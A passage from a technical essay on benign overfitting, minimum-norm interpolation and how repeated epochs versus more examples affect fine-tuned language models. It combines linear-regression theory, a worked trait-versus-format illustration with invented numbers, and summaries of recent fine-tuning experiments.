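Here $c$ is a constant and $\sigma_y^2$ measures the noise. $B$ is the error in recovering the true pattern, which is small when $r_0$ is small compared with $n$. $V$ is the error added by fitting the noise. Its first part, $k^*/n$, is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ numbers from $n$ examples, and its second part, $n/R_{k^*}$, is small when there are many more weak directions than examples. Bartlett and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so the weak directions are necessary as well as sufficient.

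With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the error from noise is $10/1{,}000 + 1{,}000/100{,}000 = 0.02$ times the noise variance, ignoring constants. With only 5,000 weak directions, it would be 0.21 times the noise variance. When there are 100,000 weak directions, the model fits the noise mostly along directions in which new inputs vary little, so the noise hardly affects its predictions. This is benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly but still predicts new data well.

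The guarantee covers only average error. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out that replacing a single training example can noticeably change a benignly overfitted model, mostly in directions that have little effect on average error. Such a model could still behave oddly on a rare prompt.

### Most networks are not quite benign

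*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) classifies learning methods by their test error as the number of training examples grows without limit. A method is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, tempered if it settles at a higher finite value, and catastrophic if the error grows without bound or, in classification, ends up no better than random guessing.

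Standard image networks trained to interpolation on partly mislabeled data were tempered: more wrong labels meant more test errors, and extra data didn't remove the effect. Stopping early made a large difference. On images of handwritten digits, a network trained for one epoch was close to benign, while an identical network trained to interpolation was tempered. In a simpler task, the correct output was always 1, and the training targets had random noise added. Test error came close to its optimum early in training. Once training error fell below the noise level, the network could improve its fit only by learning the noise, and test error rose for the rest of the run.

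Hand-written replies contain few outright errors, but the choice between equally good wordings acts like noise in this theory, since nothing in the prompt predicts it. On this reading, the late epochs mostly fit the wording. This is only an analogy, because the three classes describe the limit of unlimited data, and 100 examples are far from that limit.

Memorizing noise may also disturb a language model less than expected. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that language models memorized wrong labels by reusing the mechanisms they already had for producing correct answers, with only slight shifts in the activity of existing neurons. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) also uses benign overfitting to explain hyperfitting, in which training to near-zero loss improves the text a model generates.

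### Rare cases that a model has to memorize

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that memorization is sometimes necessary, whereas in the results so far it was at best harmless. The paper models data as a mixture of many kinds of case, a few common and most rare, so a training set contains many examples that are the only one of their kind. Some of these are outliers that will never recur. Others belong to kinds with a frequency of around $1/n$, which are individually rare but together make up a substantial share of future cases. A learner can't distinguish the two from a single example, so it has to fit the outliers too in order to do well on the kinds that recur.

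In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds of example, the frequency of the $i$-th most common kind is proportional to $1/i$, and the training set has 50,000 examples. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate. That best rate is about 15% when there are ten equally common classes.

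The argument uses a precise definition of memorization. For a training set $S$, a learning method $A$ and an example $(x_i, y_i)$, it is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

A training example's memorization score is the probability that the trained model $h$ gets the example right, minus the probability that it would have done so without that example in the training set. A large score means that the model didn't learn the answer from the rest of the data.

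How much this matters for fine-tuning depends on how varied the examples are. LIMA's 1,000 prompts were diverse, and its 13 refusals probably included several that were the only one of their kind. The model could hardly have learned from those without fitting them. But 100 short questions about obscure history, all answered with the same kind of admission, are a single common case. The other 99 replies show how to handle any one of them, so Feldman's argument gives no reason to memorize individual replies. Feldman also assumes that learning one example affects predictions on others of the same kind, not on everything. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes somewhat further and argues that a model can combine rare features memorized separately.

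### Double descent and grokking

Double descent and grokking are different phenomena from benign overfitting, though people often mention them together. In double descent, test error falls as a model gets larger, climbs to a peak where the model has just enough weights to fit the training data, and then falls again. Some networks show a similar curve over the course of training. In grokking, a small network trained on a task such as modular arithmetic fits its training examples early but starts to get other examples right only after many more epochs. Either phenomenon might encourage a developer to train well past an exact fit. However, the classic grokking experiments start from random weights, whereas a language model can usually give a sensible answer to a new prompt before fine-tuning begins. Those experiments also test the network on more problems of the same type, so they provide no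 evidence that extra epochs would separate a trait from a format that always accompanies it.

### Gradient descent ends at the nearest exact fit

The minimum-norm interpolator matters because training reaches it. Zhang and colleagues show this for linear models with a short derivation. Each update adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one such sum fits the data exactly, and it has the smallest norm of all exact fits.

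Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights $w_0$ instead of zero, and the same reasoning applies to the change in the weights. The final weights are

$$w = w_0 + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}(y - Xw_0)$$

No other exact fit is closer to $w_0$ than $w$ is. Any other exact fit can be written as $w + v$, where $v$ is not zero. Both fits give the same predictions on the training inputs, so $v is perpendicular to all of those inputs, and therefore to $w - w_0$, which is a weighted sum of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from $w_0$ to $w + v$ is $\|w - w_0\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, which is larger than the squared distance to $w$.

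For unfamiliar prompts, this means that an input perpendicular to every training input gets exactly the same prediction after fine-tuning as before. If the input partly overlaps with the training inputs, only the overlapping part's contribution to the prediction changes. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) call this "retain-plus-transfer" in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. The new data determine the weights in the directions that the new examples span, and the pretrained weights stay the same in all other directions. A set of 100 examples spans at most 100 directions, so in a model with a million directions, at least 999,900 are unchanged.

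Whether pretrained weights help depends on how well pretraining suits the new task. Kim and colleagues calculated that, for inputs that vary equally in all directions, starting from pretrained weights reduces the systematic part of the error when the distance between the two tasks' true weight vectors is less than the length of the new task's vector. But it always adds some noise from the pretraining data, so the total error can rise or fall.

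### A worked example with a trait and a format

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any language model. It applies the nearest-fit result to the developer who trains a model on replies that admit uncertainty about obscure history. Each training input has three features, all perpendicular to one another:

- a trait feature with a squared strength of 0.1, which indicates that the model lacks the answer
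- a format feature with a squared strength of 0.3, which indicates a short history question
- a private feature with a squared strength of 0.6, which belongs to that example alone, such as the name of a particular treaty

Every target is 1, meaning "admit uncertainty", and the weights start at zero, so the model has no initial tendency either way.

The dot product of an example with itself is $0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1$. Two different examples share only the trait and the format, so their dot product is 0.4. Because the examples all play the same role, the final weights are the sum of the $n$ inputs times a single number $a$. An exact fit requires each example to score 1:

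$$a\,[1 + 0.4(n-1)] = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4n}$$

A new prompt in the same format has the trait, the format and a private feature that isn't in the training data. Its dot product with each training input is 0.4, so its score is $0.4n/(0.6+0.4n)$. That is $4/4.6 = 0.87$ with 10 examples and $400/400.6 = 1.00$ with 1,000. Private features account for the 0.13 shortfall from 1 with 10 examples, but they hardly matter with 1,000.

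A prompt with the trait but not the format, such as a question about a rare drug, has a dot product of only 0.1 with each training input. Its score is $0.1n/(0.6+0.4n)$, which rises only from 0.22 with 10 examples to 0.25 with 1,000. The trait and the format always occur together, so the data don't show which one matters. The shortest solution divides the credit in proportion to squared strength, which gives the trait $0.1/(0.1+0.3)$, or a quarter. A history question that the model can answer has the format without the trait, and it scores 0.65 with 10 examples and 0.75 with 1,000, although the ideal score is 0. This is the pattern of a template, and it arises even though the model predicts nearly perfectly on data like its training data.

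Now suppose that half of the examples drop the format and keep everything else. Let $m$ examples have the format and $q$ lack it, with multipliers $a$ and $b$ for the two groups, and let $s$ be the score of a new prompt that has only the trait. Fitting the examples without the format requires $s + 0.6b = 1$. Fitting the others requires $s + 0.3ma + 0.6a = 1$. Since $s = 0.1(ma + qb)$, substituting for $a$ and $b$ gives

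$$s = \frac{G}{1+G}, \qquad G = 0.1\left(\frac{m}{0.6 + 0.3m} + \frac{q}{0.6}\right)$$

With five examples of each kind, $G = 1.07$ and $s = 0.52$. With 500 of each, $G = 83.7$ and $s = 0.99$. The format can't help to fit an example that lacks it, so the weight moves to the trait. The same formula covers sets with only a few exceptions:

| Training set | Score with trait and format | Score with trait only | Score with format only |
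|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples, all with the format | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 examples, all with the format | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 examples, 1 without the format | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 examples, 10 without the format | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 examples, 5 without the format | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 examples, 500 without the format | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The scores on familiar prompts are almost useless for telling these models apart. With 1,000 examples, they all round to 1.00, while the scores on unfamiliar prompts range from 0.25 to 0.99.

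In this example, pretraining sets both the strengths of the features and the starting weights. If the trait had a squared strength of 0.3 and the format 0.1, uniform training on 1,000 examples would give the trait three quarters of the credit instead of one quarter. If the pretrained model already gave a score of 0.4 to any prompt with the trait, training would only have to supply the remaining 0.6, and the trait-only score would end at $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.55$.

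### What more epochs change in the example

Suppose each epoch is a single update on the whole training set, with learning rate $\eta$. At each step, all examples have the same error, because they start out equal and remain so. Each update multiplies this shared error by $1 - \eta(0.6 + 0.4n)$. The weights are always a multiple of the summed inputs, so a trait-only prompt always scores a quarter of what a familiar prompt scores. In the uniform case, more epochs raise the total fit but leave the shares unchanged, so extra training doesn't turn a disposition into a template or the reverse.

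The model learns the peculiarities of single examples more slowly than what the examples share. If one reply's target differs from the others by an arbitrary quirk, each update multiplies the remaining error on that quirk by $1 - 0.6\eta$. The model learns the shared part about 8 times as fast as the quirk with 10 examples, and about 670 times as fast with 1,000. With a learning rate that removes the shared error in one update, halving the error on the quirk takes about 5 more updates with 10 examples and about 460 with 1,000. Memorization of exact wording should therefore come last, but it should come much sooner when there are few examples.

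In the mixed set, where half of the examples lack the format, additional epochs do change the shares. After the first update, the trait-only score is 40% of the score on familiar prompts. At an exact fit, it is 60% with 10 examples and 99% with 1,000. The model at first relies too much on the format, and the examples without it then correct this. With 1,000 examples, even the slower part of this correction happens about 60 times as fast as the model learns quirks, so a developer could stop training after the correction but before the model learns the quirks. With 10 examples, the two happen at nearly the same speed, so there is no good time to stop.

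*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) studies how repetition affects test error, also in linear regression. At first, training for $K$ epochs reduces test error about as much as training once on $K$ times as much fresh data. The benefit then levels off, and under one of the paper's two sets of assumptions, its ceiling grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. Repetition should therefore stop helping early when the dataset is very small. But the paper measures error on new data of the same kind as the training data, and in the example, the model's performance on such data is almost perfect anyway.

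### An experiment that resembles the example

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested something close to this on images. In their Waterbirds data, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. The background corresponds to the format, and waterbirds photographed on land are among the exceptions. They gave the exceptions extra weight in training and compared models of different sizes by their error on the group each model classified worst. A small model that couldn't fit all its training data had an error of 26.6% on its worst group. Models large enough to fit all the data had errors of at least 42.4% on theirs, although their average error was lower. On a set of celebrity photographs in which hair color correlated with gender, the corresponding errors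 were 25.6% and over 60%.

Their explanation is that large models use the background for most images and memorize the exceptions, because that requires less memorization than relying on the bird. The worked example shows the same behavior. With one exception among 10 examples, the exception's private feature supplies about 70% of its score, and the trait-only score changes only from 0.22 to 0.31.

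Balancing the groups removed the harm. In simulations with 3,000 training points, large models did worse than small ones on the worst group when 90% of the data followed the misleading pattern, but better when 50% did. Sagawa and colleagues also found that discarding examples from the majority worked much better for large models than giving the minority more weight. The illustration is at least partly consistent with this. If 990 of 1,000 examples have the format, discarding 980 of them only changes the trait-only score from 0.67 to 0.66, so the discarded examples contributed almost nothing to the trait. For a developer with a small budget, ten replies in varied formats may be more useful than hundreds in the usual one.

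These classifiers were trained on thousands of images, and the misleading feature was known. Nobody has a full list of the features that happen to accompany the trait in a set of fine-tuning replies, so balancing them all is impossible. Researchers can still vary the obvious ones, such as length, layout, subject and opening words.

### Theory for data unlike the training data

Benign overfitting concerns new data from the same source as the training data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), when the source changes, the error on the new source equals the error on the original source plus an additional term, and no theorem can guarantee that this term is small without an assumption about how the two sources are related. The usual assumption is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct response to any given input doesn't.

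Under that assumption, *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting stays benign if the new inputs vary mostly along the strong directions of the training data. If they vary substantially along the weak directions, the excess error can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A method that discards the weak directions before fitting can still achieve a rate of $1/n$, provided that the true pattern lies mainly in the strong ones. In the uniform version of the worked example, trait and format together form a single strong direction. A prompt with the trait alone lies partly along that direction and partly along one in which the training data never varied. The condition for benign overfitting therefore fails, and discarding weak directions wouldn't help, because part of the true pattern lies in the direction in which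 the data never varied.

The size of the effect can be large. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, considered what happens if the variance of the inputs is multiplied by $\alpha$ in the strong directions and by $\beta$ in the weak ones. Up to constants, the noise cost becomes

$$\alpha\,\frac{k}{n} + \beta\,\frac{n}{R_k}$$

In the earlier case with 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak directions, both fractions were 0.01. If new inputs have 50 times the variance in the weak directions, the error from fitting noise rises from 0.02 to 0.51, so noise that was harmless on familiar data now spoils the predictions. A shift can also improve accuracy. When the researchers tested linear models on altered CIFAR-10 images, blurring the images reduced variance in the weak directions and improved accuracy, while adding noise to them increased that variance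 and lowered accuracy. Knowing only that inputs differ from the training data is therefore not enough to predict failure.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved a more pessimistic result in *Malign Overfitting*. In a simple classification setting, no interpolating method can satisfy certain invariance requirements, which roughly means that a classifier should work equally well whatever the irrelevant features are. A method that stops short of interpolation can satisfy them. The proof shows that interpolation can rule out invariance, but not that it always does. In the worked example, 500 exceptions nearly eliminate the dependence on format even after an exact fit, but five exceptions among ten examples leave a large gap, 0.86 against 0.52.

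A fine-tuned single-layer linear model keeps its pretrained predictions in directions absent from the training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is no longer true with two layers, one that computes features and an output layer, or "head", that combines them. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs similar to the training data, but not those of inputs perpendicular to it. The head also changes to fit the altered features, so it no longer fits the unaltered ones.

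On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate than training only the head on familiar images (85.1% against 82.9%), but less accurate across ten sets of shifted images (59.3% against 66.2%). Even when the researchers stopped training early, at a point chosen using the shifted images themselves, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% on those images, against 67.1% for the head alone. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the best results, with 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones.

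This result probably overstates the danger for language models. The distortion in the theorem occurs because a new head with random or zero weights has to change a great deal. A language model usually keeps its pretrained output layer during fine-tuning, and Kumar and colleagues proved that, with perfect pretrained features, a head that already suits them causes no distortion. Their smallest training set also had about 20,000 images. The experiment does show that a stopping rule can't repair a fault present throughout training, which is also true of the uniform case in the worked example.

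### How far the results carry over to language models

The bridge from linear models to language models is an approximation. If fine-tuning moves the weights $\theta$ only a little from their pretrained values $\theta_0$, the output for a prompt $x$ is roughly

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

This is linear in the change of weights, and the features of a prompt are its gradient, which lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. Pretraining determines these gradients, so it determines whether two prompts overlap because of their format or the situation they describe.

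*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) proves that the approximation can remain accurate if training includes a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. Without the penalty, the paper's bound on how far the weights may drift grows in proportion to training time. It also cites earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always behave linearly. The approximation is thus least secure for a model trained for many epochs, the case of most interest here.

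The loss also differs. The linear results mostly use squared error, which an exact fit brings to zero. With the loss used for language models, a token's probability can always get closer to 1, so training never reaches an exact fit. Developers also tend to use optimizers that rescale the step for each weight, and these need not end at the nearest solution by ordinary distance. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that, for some other measures of distance, whether overfitting is benign can depend on the exact distribution of the data.

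More fundamentally, these theorems describe prediction error, not behavior. A score of 0.25 in the worked example doesn't mean that a language model would admit uncertainty on 25% of drug questions. It might do so on none, if some other response remains more probable, or on nearly all. The example also assumes that the trait is the weaker feature. In a real model it could be the stronger one, and research on emergent misalignment has found cases in which a general solution is more efficient than a narrow one.

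The strengths can at least be measured in principle. Before any fine-tuning, a developer could compute a pretrained model's gradients for a training reply and for replies to other prompts that share only its trait or only its format, then compare how much the training reply's gradient overlaps with each of the others. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues already use the overlaps among training examples to predict how well LoRA will perform on the trained task. Extending the comparison to unfamiliar prompts would predict the results of the changed-format and changed-subject tests, and running those tests on the fine-tuned model would show whether the linear approximation holds.

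## Experiments comparing more epochs with more examples

In linear regression, repeating a very small dataset stops helping early. In 2026, two groups tested repetition in language models by fixing the number of training updates and comparing more epochs on fewer examples with fewer epochs on more examples. In both cases, more epochs on fewer examples clearly worked better. Both groups trained on long chains of thought, the written reasoning before an answer, which often runs to thousands of tokens. Part of the gain on such data can come from learning form, because a model must learn to end its reasoning before it can give an answer.

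### Thirty-two epochs on 1,600 examples

Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models that had received no assistant training, using Olmo 3 project data that covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation. They drew nested training sets of 200 to 51,200 examples, none longer than 10,000 tokens. They trained on one example per update, so one epoch on 51,200 examples, 32 epochs on 1,600 and 128 epochs on 400 all take 51,200 updates. Each combination of set size and number of epochs was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. The team chose each model's learning rate using the one-epoch run on the largest set, which should have favored more data, if anything.

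They tested the models on GPQA and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests and token accuracy, the share of tokens in a sample of training responses for which the model's top prediction was correct.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Its token accuracy | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Its token accuracy |
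|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 78.8% | 18.9% | 16.2% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 88.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100.0% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 100.0% | 34.4% | 18.7% | 100.0% |
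| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100.0% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Olmo3-7B reached 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Adding more fresh data did little for single-epoch training. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems with solutions written by Qwen3-8B, one epoch scored 10.6% with 6,400 examples and 13.3% with 25,600. Training for 32 epochs on 200 examples scored 24.5%, with a quarter as many updates as the 25,600-example run.

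Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using token accuracy to decide when to stop adding epochs, since the gains level off once a model correctly predicts nearly every training token. Measuring it takes little compute and requires no validation set. This works well for Olmo3-7B but stops training too late for Qwen3-4B, which did best at 96.1% token accuracy and had lost 3.4 points by the time token accuracy reached 99.9%. By 128 epochs, Qwen3-4B's score had fallen from 29.1% to 12.4%. Repetition may not be the only cause, because the 128-epoch model was trained on 400 different examples and the 8-epoch model on 6,400.

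Validation loss rose with the number of epochs, as it did in LIMA, and the models' predictions became more confident. The usual worry is that such training makes a model forget what it knew, so the team tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Repeated training on 200 examples lowered the score less than single-epoch training on larger sets did. However, MMLU doesn't measure instruction following, and O'Neill and colleagues found that extra epochs often damaged it.

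### How much of the gain is learning to finish

Olmo3-7B trained for one epoch finished only 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% when trained for 32 epochs. Unfinished responses count as wrong, so a model can score much higher just by learning to stop and state an answer.

A breakdown of 792 responses to GPQA questions makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. (The overall scores differ a little from those in the main results.)

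| Epochs | Examples | Finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Overall accuracy is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of the finished responses. If the one-epoch model had finished 98.6% of its responses and kept its 43.0% accuracy on them, it would have scored 42.4%, slightly more than the 16-epoch model. By this arithmetic, the 16-epoch model's entire gain comes from learning to finish its responses.

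That probably overstates the case, because the questions the one-epoch model finished were probably the easier ones. The 16-epoch model finished 537 more responses and got 212 more right, or 39% of the additional responses. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, so the model was doing more on those questions than stopping and guessing. On AIME, guessing almost never works because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 16 attempts per problem, the one-epoch model solved 14 of the 30 problems from 2024 at least once, and the 16-epoch model solved 24. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of finishing, 99% of problems would have had at least one finished attempt. So the one-epoch model either consistently failed to finish the hard problems or reasoned less well.

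To separate the two, a tester could cut off each model's trace after a fixed number of tokens, make it answer immediately, and compare the scores. If the one-epoch model caught up, repetition would have taught the many-epoch model mainly how to conclude its reasoning.

It is also unclear why repetition should help a model finish. Each example contains one end marker and each update uses one example, so every run in the table trained on 51,200 end markers, and their number cannot explain the difference. The greater confidence of the models trained with more repetition may be part of the reason. The models sample tokens at random, and a long trace has many chances to include a bad token that causes the model to go wrong. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this, a trace of 10,000 tokens avoids it 37% of the time, compared with 90% if the chance is 1 in 100,000. This explanation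 is a conjecture, and Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem.

### Traces that end in wrong answers

The same team then tested whether the reasoning in the examples had to be correct. They sorted the Qwen3-8B solutions by whether the final answer was correct, then trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on either 400 correct or 400 incorrect solutions. The model scored 29.3% on GPQA, 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% on AIME 2025 after training on incorrect solutions, compared with 23.4%, 37.3% and 34.2% after training on correct ones. These are single runs on small tests, so the safest conclusion is that the wrong answers did no harm. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that incorrect solutions may come from harder problems, which would make them useful for training.

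Training on solutions by Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model, also worked. Olmo3-7B scored 21.6% after 32 epochs on 200 of these solutions, compared with 2.2% after one epoch on 6,400. The quality of the source mattered more at larger training budgets. With 25,600 updates, the best scores were 20.8% for the weaker source and 35.5% for the stronger one.

If the model had been learning mathematical facts from the examples, wrong solutions should have hurt it. Wrong and right solutions share the steps of a long attempt: breaking up the problem, trying something, checking it, going back, and eventually committing to an answer. A model could learn these steps as a procedure or only as a way of writing, and these results fit both.

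### The dip and recovery on other subjects

A stricter test is to train a model on one subject and evaluate it on others. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen3-14B for eight epochs on about 20,000 mathematics problems. A larger model wrote the reasoning traces, and the team kept only those with correct answers. The dataset is much larger than LIMA's, so the experiment is better evidence about repetition than about very small datasets.

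The table gives averages over three runs. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The last column is the average length of a response to a GPQA question.

| Epochs completed | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 29.3% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 1 | 46.1% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 2 | 51.7% | 48.2% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
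| 4 | 60.0% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 8 | 63.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

All three scores dropped sharply at first and later rose above their starting values. Ren and colleagues argue that some earlier studies stopped during this dip and wrongly concluded that fine-tuning doesn't generalize. The scores were lowest a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Science and programming had recovered by the end of that epoch, before the model had seen any example twice, but instruction following didn't recover until the fourth.

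Some models had not fully recovered their instruction following after eight epochs. On IFEval, Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and ended at 42.3%, while InternLM2.5-20B went from 51.1% to 46.9%. Both improved greatly in mathematics, so better reasoning can come with worse instruction following.

The wording of the traces also changed during training. Ren and colleagues counted phrases that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" and "let me recheck". Before training, these appeared less than once per thousand tokens on GPQA. Halfway through the first epoch, they appeared 15 times per thousand tokens in correct responses and 26 times in incorrect ones, while accuracy was still slightly below its starting level. By the end of training, the rates had fallen to 9 and 10, and accuracy had risen to 63%. The model seems to have learned a template first and something more useful later, since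 it began using these phrases before its accuracy improved and used them less as accuracy rose.

### Three schedules with 640 updates

Ren and colleagues also ran three schedules with 640 updates each.

| | 20,000 examples, batch 256, 8 epochs | 2,500 examples, batch 32, 8 epochs | 20,000 examples, batch 32, 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.0% | 61.7% | 48.0% |
| GPQA | 63.3% | 59.9% | 46.8% |
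| LiveCodeBench | 55.1% | 51.7% | 45.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.4% | 73.6% | 70.5% |
| IFEval | 68.9% | 63.4% | 59.8% |
| HaluEval | 72.8% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

In both the second and third columns, the model was trained on about 20,000 examples, counting repeats. Eight epochs on 2,500 examples beat one epoch on 20,000 by 13 to 14 points on AIME and GPQA, and by less on the other benchmarks except HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up information. On IFEval, the eight-epoch score was still slightly below the untrained model's 64.2%.

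The first schedule did better still on most tests, which Ren and colleagues attribute to more varied data. But it also processed eight times as many examples, in larger batches, so the improvement can't be attributed to variety alone. When fresh examples are available, repeating a large set is better than repeating a small one, provided the developer can pay for the extra computation.

The team also tried to make the model overfit by training for 16 epochs on the full set. When the learning rate decayed as usual, scores mostly held or improved. With a constant rate, some began to fall late in training. With a constant rate twice as high, scores dropped sharply after the fourth epoch: LiveCodeBench fell from 51.3% to 30.9%, below the untrained model's 37.5%, and AIME fell from 56.7% to 37.0%. Responses became longer again, but unfinished responses probably don't fully explain the drop. After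 14 epochs, the average LiveCodeBench response was 13,100 tokens, close to the length in the successful run, yet the score was only 34.8%. The number of epochs a model can train for before its scores drop therefore depends heavily on the learning rate.

### Learning to reason from an arithmetic game

In the game Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. This requires trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for eight epochs on 20,000 Countdown traces. The model's accuracy rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024, from 41.8% to 53.0% on GPQA, and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench.

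For comparison, they trained the same model on their mathematics problems with the exploratory reasoning removed, leaving only the final solutions. That model reached 17.0% on AIME, so search traces from a simple number game helped more with competition mathematics than thousands of clean mathematical solutions did. Learning to finish within the token limit can't explain the gain from the search traces, because the untrained model's AIME responses averaged only 3,900 tokens, far below the limit of 32,768.

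The training thus passed the changed-subject test, and two further results make it less likely that it did so merely by instilling a habit of writing long, self-checking traces. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started out weaker at mathematics, and training on the same Countdown traces raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Small models also learned the form of long reasoning without gaining its benefits.

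After eight epochs on the mathematics traces, Qwen3-1.7B's average response on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 1,700 tokens to 16,800, while its accuracy fell from 58.9% to 56.2%. On GPQA, its accuracy fell from 14.3% to 9.4%, with responses averaging 28,200 tokens. In one number-theory problem, the model found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers, until it ran out of tokens. Accuracy improved on some tests, including MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 22.0% to 33.7%.

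Ren and colleagues then compared how well the trained 1.7B and 14B models predicted the tokens of 11 long training traces. The larger model's advantage was mainly on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark where the reasoning changes direction. The small model had learned to carry out local calculations but was much worse at predicting when to reconsider.

The same long, self-checking examples and the same number of epochs gave Qwen3-14B a useful procedure but gave the small model mostly a template. Such prose is therefore not enough by itself, and the result depends on what the model could do before fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B may already have been able to search and check its work, and needed training only to do so regularly. Kopiczko and colleagues similarly interpret their own results as repetition bringing out existing abilities. This would explain why 200 examples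 can be enough and why wrong answers do no harm.

### A proposed mechanism from small networks

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in small networks that start from random weights. In one of their tasks, sparse parity, the input is a string of 20 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of six of them. The network has to learn which six from the examples. Training on 16,384 examples solved the task in about 1,500 updates. Training on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000 updates, and each update used 64 times as much compute.

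Their explanation concerns the balance between layers. In the simplified network they analyze, the output is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(w \cdot x)^2 - 1$$

where the weights $w$ must find the relevant inputs and $a$ is a single output weight. The update to $w$ is proportional to $a$, which starts close to zero, so $w$ barely moves until $a$ has grown. In any finite sample, inputs and labels are slightly correlated by chance. Repeating the sample applies the same chance push to $a$ at every update, whereas in a stream of fresh examples these pushes mostly cancel.

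With $N$ examples, the chance push is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, and the push from the true pattern is about $1/d$, where $d$ is the length of the input. For $d = 100$ and $N = 400$, these are 0.05 and 0.01, so $a$ at first grows about five times as fast on the small sample. Once $a$ is large enough, training switches to the full data to learn the pattern accurately. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the total number of updates is proportional to $N^{1/4}$, so using one sixteenth as many examples in the first phase halves the bound.

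Liu and colleagues tested this by training first on random labels, which contain no information about the task. The model still learned the real task faster afterwards. Setting a separate learning rate or starting scale for each layer greatly reduced the advantage of small datasets, and sometimes removed it.

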